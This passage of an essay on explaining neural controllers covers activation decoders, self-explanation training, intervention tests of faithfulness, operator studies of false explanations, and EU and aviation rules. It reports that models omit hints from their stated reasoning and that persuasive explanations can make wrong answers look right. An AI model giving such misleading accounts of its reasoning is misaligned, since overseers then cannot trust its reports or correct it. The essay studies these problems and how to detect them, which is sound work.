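3. Give the question to the decoder with placeholders in it, and insert the activations at the placeholders, rescaled to a suitable size.
4. Train the decoder to produce the correct answer.
5. Ask it about new activations.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that Step 3 resembles steering. Both add a vector to a model's activations, but steering does it to change that model's behavior, while the decoder does it to describe a different model without changing it.

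These decoders seem to have been tried only on language models. For a controller, the main difficulty would be getting the correct answers for step 2. If they came from people who watched the car, the decoder would learn to give people's reasons, as the narrators trained on human remarks did.

Experiments can supply better answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what a feature responds to, what replacing certain activations would do, and what removing part of the input would do. For the last task, they gave the model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, then trained a copy of the model to predict whether and how removing the hint would change the answer. The table shows how often explanations of the language model Qwen3-8B were exactly right.

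| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted in only 8.6% of cases that the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint changed the answer in about half. Training largely fixed models' failure to mention hints, which had made their ordinary reasoning unreliable.

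Li, Guo and colleagues argue that a model has privileged access to its own workings, since it explained itself better than a different model did. But in their tests of describing features, Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 on the features of its close relative Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 76.2 on its own. Having similar activations therefore seems to be enough to describe a model's features as well as the model itself can.

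This training has also apparently been tried only on language models, but it would suit controllers. An engineer can run the invented car on thousands of altered states and record the results, for example that it stops braking in state I when the image is brighter. A model trained on these records would learn how the car actually behaves instead of how an observer guesses it behaves. It would still be unreliable for kinds of change missing from the records.

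### The decoder's sentence needs a test too

A decoder's sentence is also an explanation, and it can mislead in several ways. The decoder may leave out information in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what a decoder can put into words. The decoder may also fill in what is usual, for example by writing "pedestrian" because it has detected a crossing. And it may correctly report something that the controller represents but doesn't use, like the name of the new object in the robot experiments.

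A second decoder that explained the first would also need testing, as would any decoder added after it. Asking the decoder how sure it is does not solve this problem either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites findings that a model's activations can contain signs of uncertainty that its written confidence does not reflect.

Intervention avoids this regress because it checks the sentence against the controller's actions instead of against more words. The causal definition of faithfulness calls for overwriting the text, but a decoder's text never reaches the planner, so the intervention has to change the activations instead. Suppose a decoder writes that the invented car is braking in state I because the image is dark. If the explanation is right, removing k should stop the braking in state I and make no difference in state C. An engineer can check both predictions without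 trusting the decoder.

The check is limited because the engineer must first find the signal for "dark", usually with a probe, and the probe may have found a related signal instead, such as the one for rain. Running the controller on real dark and rainy images can help to tell the two apart. Li, Guo and colleagues write that when the stakes are high, such self-descriptions must always be validated by more rigorous methods.

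### Quantities without a word

Some of what a controller computes may have no name, and a decoder that can only write sentences would have to use the closest available name. Control of high-speed airflow is an example. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (Jagtap, 2026), which reports no new experiment, discusses learned controllers that read a few pressure sensors on a surface and operate small jets of air, for example to steady a shock wave on a wing. The useful facts about such a controller include the position of the shock, the delay between a pressure reading and the jet's response, and the phase of the jet relative to the shock's movement.

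The explanation "The jet fires shortly after the shock moves forward" can describe both a jet that damps the shock's motion and one that amplifies it. Suppose the shock swings back and forth every 10 milliseconds. If a jet that fires 2 milliseconds after the shock starts to move forward damps the swing, one that fires after 7 milliseconds, half a cycle later, would amplify it.

Other quantities are mixtures with no everyday name, such as the pendulum rule's combination of 0.24 of a position with 0.97 of an angular velocity. A network can form many such mixtures. A controller trained in a simulator may even respond to the simulator's errors. Jagtap warns that one could become tuned to the way a crude simulation smears a shock, smearing that does not occur in real air.

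A reconstruction of a network's activations can score well overall and still lose detail that the controller needs, as a surrogate with high average fidelity can. Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 movements in a plan before passing them through a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's reconstruction accounted for over 95% of the variation in the averaged activations, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because averaging removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

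Jagtap proposes testing explanations of the airflow controller by removing sensors, which requires no words for the internal quantities. Removing the sensors that an explanation marks as important should make control worse, and removing those it marks as irrelevant should not. His tools treat the controller as a black box, so they could show that it depends on a sensor near the shock, but not what it computes from the reading. To find out, an engineer could train a probe to estimate the shock's position or phase from the network's internal activity, then shift that value inside the network and measure whether the jet's timing shifts with it. The explanation would then be a graph of jet timing against shock phase, with a sentence defining the axes.

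## Whether explanations help operators, and what the rules require

Operators usually can't probe a network or erase a truck from its camera images to check an explanation. They must decide how to respond to the sentence on their screen. It can affect them in four ways that are easy to confuse: they may trust the controller more, predict its behavior better, intervene at the right time, or find the cause of a fault afterwards.

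Suppose the invented car follows another car at dusk, brakes because the image is dark, and writes "the car ahead is close". An operator who believes this may trust the car more, because it seems careful. But they won't expect it to brake on an empty road in an unlit tunnel, so they won't take over before the tunnel. If a lorry then hits the car from behind, they will probably start by checking how the car measures distance rather than how it responds to dark images.

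Researchers often measure only trust. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) separates trust from actual use, understanding of a system's limits, and readiness to take over, since a person can gladly hand over the driving and be unable to take it back. Trust ratings also depend on when researchers ask. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tested drivers in a simulated car that let them do other things but sometimes required them to take over. Their trust fell immediately when the automation failed but later recovered completely.

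### Experts on underwater vehicles

Operators of underwater vehicles can't see the vehicle and have only an unreliable link to it. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, built a chat program that answers questions such as "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?". An expert thought aloud while watching recorded missions, and the team turned the remarks into a decision tree. The program compares the tree with the vehicle's status and history, then fills in a template with the possible reasons and a confidence level for each. Its explanations are therefore an observer's account, like those of the narrators described earlier, and the method would work equally well for a neural controller.

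The team tested three styles of answer on 21 people who worked on software for such vehicles, seven for each style. Everyone watched the same three missions.

| Style | Trust (out of 100) | Self-rated understanding (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| All likely reasons, in detail | 76.7 | 5.31 |
| Only the likeliest reason, in detail | 68.4 | 5.00 |
| All likely reasons, briefly | 72.0 | 5.86 |

A short explanation was that the vehicle was getting a GPS fix. The long version added that it was doing so at the start of a survey, to improve the data. Trust was highest with the long explanations, while understanding was highest with the short ones. Giving only one reason made the program seem inconsistent in one mission, because the most likely reason changed between two questions. The other groups had already seen both possibilities.

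Chiyah Garcia and colleagues tested each explanation style on seven people and found no significant differences in trust. They report significant differences in understanding, but their test seems to have treated several ratings from one person as if they came from different people. Scores from 21 people that overlapped this much could not have produced such a large test statistic. They also measured understanding by whether participants agreed that the explanations had helped, and never asked them to predict the vehicle's next move or diagnose a fault. This matters because readers of language-model narration often liked texts that did not help them predict.

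*Explain Yourself* (2018), a shorter paper on the same program, reports informal feedback that words such as "likely" may reduce users' confidence in the system. The team took this as a reason to avoid such words in high-risk work. But users should be less confident in a reason the system gives if that reason is uncertain, and a designer who aims for trust could remove a useful warning.

### Alerts before automatic braking

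In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) measured driving as well as attitudes. In a simulator, 64 students drove a 12 km course. The car braked by itself for sudden hazards, such as debris or a pedestrian, and the students did the rest of the driving. They were split into four groups of 16. One group heard no message, and the other three each heard a different alert about a second from the braking: "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead", or "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead".

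Students who heard the reason accepted the system more. Their combined ratings of how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it was averaged 24.3, compared with 21.4 for those who heard no reason. Their driving was not safer in general. Of six measures, including collisions and missed stop signs, the groups differed only in how often the car ran over the edge of the road. This happened 2.81 times on average for students who heard only the action, and 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. For students who did not hear the action, adding the reason made no difference. Hearing "Obstacle ahead" therefore seems to have made the car more acceptable without making anyone drive better than students who heard no message.

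Drivers who got the combined message drove most safely, but Koo and colleagues report that this message also bothered drivers most. If their scoring worked as they describe, the published emotion scores show the opposite, so the size of this effect is unclear. The safety result is also fragile, because the published statistic for road-edge errors corresponds to a P value of about 0.011, and a strict correction for six measures would require one below 0.0083.

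The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its content. According to *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), trust rose in studies where an automated car explained its actions beforehand, but not in a study where it explained them afterward. The medicine-bottle experiment had a similar result. These findings are all about trust, though, and an early explanation can still be wrong.

### When the reason is false

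In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds, with explanations on the dashboard and in a synthetic voice. Each drive had three versions, two of them with deliberately wrong explanations. In one example, the car braked for a pedestrian. The explanation was correct in one version, gave the right action but named a cyclist as the reason in another, and in the third said the car was merging right for a cyclist. The driving was the same in every version, and always lawful and safe.

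| Rating | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

People thought less of the same driving when it came with a false explanation. An operator who reacts this way might take over from a controller that is driving well, so false explanations can do harm even when the driving is good. But the reaction has some basis, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may have a perception problem that will affect its driving in other situations.

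These reasons were false but hardly plausible, because viewers could see who was crossing the road. Each person also saw all three versions of a drive, which made the errors easier to notice. "The car ahead is close" is more dangerous in state I, because there is a car ahead.

The closest test of convincing but unreliable explanations used exam questions. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged a language model's answers to science and maths problems that most of them could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group of 25 people saw something different beside the answer.

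| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues claim in their abstract that traces and later arguments both make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their table does not support this for traces, since people accepted wrong answers just as often without one. For later arguments, the rise is under four points on about 100 judgements per group, which could easily be due to chance. The same is true of the seven-point drop when people saw both sides, which the paper presents as the remedy. The data do suggest that traces and one-sided arguments helped people accept right answers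 but did not help them reject wrong ones, which is most of an operator's job.

The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. People said the later argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model wrote the argument after the answer was finished, so it could not have contributed to the answer. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but they judged answers less accurately when they found it helpful (56% correct, compared with 67%).

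*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers' agreement with a model's answer influenced their trust more than anything else, even when the reasoning contained a flaw. Readers who missed the flaw trusted the model almost as much as if the reasoning had been sound. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes similar findings and uses the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong output look right.

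These results come from exam answers, so they apply only loosely to moving vehicles. A direct test would show two groups of operators the same recorded drives, giving one group the true cause of each action and the other a false cause that fits the scene. It would then measure whether they took over before the next failure, such as the invented car entering the tunnel. No one seems to have run this experiment with neural controllers yet.

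### Explanations that people can check

Overreliance means accepting a system's wrong output or handing it a decision it should not make. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. An explanation that points to something visible can do both.

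In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers inspected products with help from an AI. Some also saw a heatmap of where the AI had located a possible defect. Workers with the heatmap overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without it, and followed 98.6% of its correct ones, compared with 93.5%. They could look at the marked spot and see whether there was a scratch, so for this purpose it hardly mattered whether the heatmap was faithful to the network.

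Text explanations can work in a similar way. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations for fact-checking that picked out the relevant passages and described how they supported the AI's verdict. People followed wrong advice no more often with these explanations than with none, whereas earlier studies had found that free-standing summaries could mislead. The paper warns that selectively quoted evidence could still be very persuasive.

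There is also evidence from the supervision of uncrewed vehicles that explanations help operators. In the task described in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a person accepts or rejects a program's choice of vehicle for a mission, and the display shows how the program weighed each vehicle's capabilities. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites reviews that associate more of this information with more accurate decisions, without extra decision time or a greater sense of workload. But this display is faithful by construction because it shows the program's own weights, while a sentence from a driving model has no such guarantee.

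*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of diagnosis. Air traffic controllers commented aloud as they watched two programs direct simulated traffic. For any aircraft, a display marked the others that the program treated as relevant. The controllers noticed that Hawk, a rule-based program, had marked an aircraft that another was catching up at only 12 knots, and worked out that Hawk was too cautious about slow catch-ups. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk was still steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation.

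The second program, Falcon, also displayed its complete plans, which the controllers found useful but demanding to interpret. Controllers who understood either program did not always trust it. One described becoming steadily more negative as the same failure recurred, a reaction that a useful explanation should allow. The findings are preliminary and come from comments rather than scores. Neither program is a neural network, and the displays used marks and lines instead of sentences.

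### Reading time and reaction time

The controllers had time to think. At 12 knots, an aircraft needs five minutes to gain one nautical mile on another, and the required separation is five nautical miles. A driver has far less. People read about four words a second and hear about two and a half in ordinary speech, which gives these approximate times:

| Text | Words | To read | To hear |
|---|---|---|---|
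| "Obstacle ahead" | 2 | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |
| "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | 7 | 1.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Alpamayo's sentence about nudging right for a stopped truck | 14 | 3.5 s | 5.6 s |
| A trace of 40 tokens | about 30 | 7.5 s | 12 s |

In the simulator study by Koo and colleagues, if the voice started the longest message one second before the car braked, it would still have been speaking when the braking began. This may be part of why drivers disliked that message.

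Takeover experiments show how much time a driver might have to take control. *Highly automated driving* gave people who might be reading a text on a side screen eight seconds to respond to a takeover request by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* allowed 30 seconds for people who might have been asleep in a reclined seat. Its spoken request was 15 words long and lasted about six seconds. In the eight-second experiment, the same message would have left about two seconds to look at the road, decide and act.

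A full trace is even less practical. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 225 m while its driver reads 40 tokens and, at ten plans a second, replaces its plan 75 times. The text may be out of date before the driver finishes reading it. When a driver must intervene quickly, words can usefully do no more than direct their attention, and a tone or a mark on the windscreen may do that sooner.

Explanations can still improve fast interventions if operators read them beforehand. An operator who learned last week that the car brakes when its images are dark can turn the automation off before a tunnel. Rules and summaries that cover many situations suit this use better than comments on single actions. Explanations read during operation suit slower supervision. One of the underwater vehicles in *Explain Yourself* was still 15 minutes from a waypoint, which was long enough to ask several questions.

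Accident investigators have time to read long explanations. But a convincing false cause could lead to the wrong repair, and the pedestrian or shadow that might have shown it was false is gone. Investigators therefore need faithfulness most, along with recorded sensor data to rerun the controller on.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems, and two of its articles concern explanations. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must also describe, where applicable, what information the system can provide to help explain its output.

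Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. These duties involve prediction, intervention and diagnosis, so an explanation that only increases trust satisfies none of them, and one that makes people less watchful works against the article.

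Neither article mentions faithfulness or sets a test for it. Article 14 arguably implies it, because an operator who believes a false reason has not interpreted the output correctly. On a narrower reading, interpreting "brake" or "risk: 0.8" means knowing what the output stands for, not how the network arrived at it. This reading seems closer to the wording, but an explanation that regularly misled operators about the system's limits would be hard to defend under either.

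An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties in 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. Their reach over physical controllers is narrower than it first appears:

- **Critical infrastructure** is on the list of uses, but only for safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic management, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's preamble describes these as parts that protect people or equipment and that the system does not need in order to function. On that description, a network that watches a pipe for dangerous pressure is covered, while one that runs the pumps from day to day may not be.
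- **Cars and aircraft** come under separate EU safety laws, and Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to them directly. The EU must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. August 2028 is therefore not a date by which cars must explain themselves.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, but this right does not cover the critical infrastructure systems on the list.

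### Aviation and automated driving

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for faithfulness. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The paper distinguishes what pilots and air traffic controllers need during operation from what developers and investigators need. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that build on this work.

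A fluent story with no connection to the computation should not count as "reliable" information about how a system "produces its results". The requirement for suitable timing is also consistent with the arithmetic above. But the concept paper is guidance rather than law, and it doesn't prescribe an experiment such as replacing a trace or erasing the object the trace names, so an applicant and the agency would have to agree on what counts as evidence.

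The main new document on automated driving in 2026 is a draft United Nations regulation, which a UN working party approved in January and sent to its parent body for adoption. It relies on a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough), audits of the manufacturer, tests, and monitoring of vehicles on the road. It requires clear information for users about whether the system is driving and when they must take over, but not the reasons for each manoeuvre. A manufacturer could probably comply even if the car's explanations gave the wrong cause for a manoeuvre, provided that the safety case did not rely on those explanations.
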